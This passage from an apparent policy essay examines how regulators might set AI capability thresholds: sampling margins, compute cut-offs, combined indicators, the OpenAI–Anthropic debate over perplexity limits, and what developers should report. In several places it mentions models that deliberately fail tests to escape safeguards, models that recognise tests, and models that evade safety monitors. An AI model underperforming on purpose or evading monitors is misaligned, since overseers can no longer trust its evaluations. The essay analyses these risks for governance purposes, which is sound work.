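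This covers only sampling error. Models also improve after a test, as developers train them further or give them better tools. The extra margin needed for this can be roughly estimated from METR's figures. If time horizons double every four months and the curve has the slope of 0.6 found for Opus 4.6, the odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, every four months. A success rate of 40% would become 50%. A company that tests every four months would then need about ten more percentage points of margin, and one that tests every two months about five. The growth rate comes from a series of different models, so a single model could well improve more slowly.

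The rule also needs an allowance for weak elicitation. Suppose the company thinks skilled attackers could get a success rate ten percentage points higher than its own staff did. The table adds the allowances one at a time and applies the 5% limit on false clearance from the second row onward.

| What the margin covers | Highest score that clears the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (point estimate) | 49 of 100 |
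| Sampling error | 41 |
| Also four months of growth | 31 |
| Also a ten-point elicitation gap | 22 |

With all three allowances, a model with a true rate of 30% would trigger safeguards 95% of the time, even if better elicitation added nothing and the model never improved. The allowance for elicitation may also be far too small. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one hacking test from 5% to 71%, and no usable margin covers a gap that large. A rule therefore has to require strong elicitation, and new tests when better tools appear.

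Raman and colleagues recommend very conservative thresholds for similar reasons, particularly when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them later and users can remove the safeguards. They suggest, for example, a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. That choice reflects a judgement about what could go wrong, which cannot be derived from a sample of any size.

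### Compute thresholds

A regulator can also rely less on scores, for example by setting a threshold on training compute. The usual objection is that compute is a poor proxy for capability, and this objection has become stronger.

The laws that used compute were based on the assumption that developers would get better models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training methods differ in how much capability they produce per unit of compute. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in capability.

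In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Those models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. Vladimir Nesov notes in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest models could still exceed it, since McCandlish said only "most". The discussion began with a post expressing concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous models trained on smaller ones.

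Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models but also more harmless ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that a proposed cut-off of 10^25 FLOPs could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27, at least ten times what McCandlish disclosed for most of the year's Claude models. Evidently, only a model's developer can calculate its compute precisely.

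### Safeguards by default and combined indicators

A regulator could instead require safeguards for every frontier model. In the running example, this would eliminate false clearances but produce a false alarm for every model below 50%. If developers could get an exemption by proving that their model was safe, this would become the upper-bound rule. Developers would again have an incentive to run more tasks, and a model that deliberately failed tests could still get an exemption.

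The main objection is that developers of harmless models would bear the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI were able to adopt biological safeguards without clear evidence that they were necessary because those safeguards were affordable, but stronger ones may not be. The safeguards may also fail. Raman and colleagues judged in early 2025 that users could circumvent virtually all of them with cleverly worded prompts or undo them with further training. They suggest a narrower default, in which regulators prohibit the use of models in sensitive areas such as healthcare or lending when risk estimates are very uncertain.

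A rule can also weigh several indicators together, as Raman and colleagues recommend when no single measure is reliable enough. This helps if the indicators have different weaknesses. For example, training compute does not depend on whether the model recognises a test, and an uplift study can show whether a high benchmark score matters in practice.

But the error rates depend on how the rule combines the indicators. Suppose the company runs three independent sets of 100 tasks and uses the point estimate for each. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% on all three will trigger safeguards 90% of the time if one high score is enough, but only 16% of the time if all three must be high. If the rule only requires officials to consider everything, nobody can calculate its error rates, and a developer can emphasise whichever indicator suits it. Indicators can also share a flaw. If a model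 deliberately fails all three sets of tasks, the matching low scores are not evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Perplexity, a precise measure of the wrong thing

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a measure that has almost none of the sampling problems of a 100-task test. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. For N tokens,

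loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

and perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the loss, also called log-perplexity, and they measure it after pretraining.

In a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure in a post on 30 November. According to *OpenAI wants limits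 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Every token is an observation, so sampling error can be tiny. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, a million independent tokens would give a standard error of 0.0015, much less than the width of Pachocki's window. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error would be larger. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges testing its models on a small amount of text. But adding text takes far less work than writing more hacking tasks.

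Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison, which used OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

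| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose a regulator wanted to stop models that score above 140 and banned any model with a loss below 0.89. The ban would stop GPT-4.5, which scores 137, and allow o1 and o3, which score more than 140. Testing the models on a billion more tokens would not correct these errors. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart but differ little in loss.

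Kaplan's second objection, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that developers could easily game the limit by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend.

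Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing these averages would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

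Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also proposed using other measurements and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would still help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow one source of progress and companies could amend it later. They also think it is plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on perplexity would come too late.

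Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than loss does, but measuring them involves the same difficulties as capability evaluations, including small samples, elicitation and models that recognise tests.

### What developers should report

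Whichever rule a regulator chooses, outsiders can check a decision only if the developer reports enough detail. For each percentage, the developer should give the numbers of passes, tasks and trials per task, a confidence interval and the method it used. Raman and colleagues want developers to document the uncertainty and limitations of every safety evaluation and report them to regulators or internal review boards, red teams and auditors.

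The report must also specify the unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation. Suppose the company runs its model five times on each of the 100 tasks, and the model passes 225 of the 500 trials. If the company treats the trials as independent, the upper bound is about 49% and the upper-bound rule clears the model. But if the model always passes or always fails a given task, the result is really 45 passes on 100 tasks, the upper bound is about 54%, and the company has to add safeguards. If the rule did not specify the unit, whoever analysed the data could decide whether safeguards were required by choosing one.

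Official guidance already covers part of the problem of imprecise measurement. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES method pools results across tasks. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a maximum error rate for a safety decision.

The developer should also set its evaluation plan before the first trial. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should settle any disagreement about a capability threshold while they design the evaluation, because a dispute over the final results is much more damaging. A useful plan would state the number of tasks, the score that triggers action, the grounds for excluding a broken task and the conditions for further testing. If the developer filed the plan with the regulator and had to report every run, it could no longer run five evaluations and publish only the lowest score.

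A plan does not show whether the developer elicited the model's abilities well or graded it fairly, so someone else has to repeat the evaluation. California's SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach but concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Kaplan proposes embedding outside auditors in the companies, where they could also check models that the public cannot use.

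The rule must say how to combine the two results. Suppose an outside laboratory runs 100 new tasks. If the company had to add safeguards unless both tests cleared the model under the upper-bound rule, a model at 50% would avoid safeguards 0.2% of the time, but a model at 40% would trigger them 61% of the time. Pooling the 200 results would reduce that false alarm rate to about 14%, but a model at 50% would then avoid safeguards about 4% of the time. The regulator should compare the two scores before pooling the results. A gap of more than about 14 points would be unusual by chance alone and would suggest that the two teams had elicited or graded the model differently.
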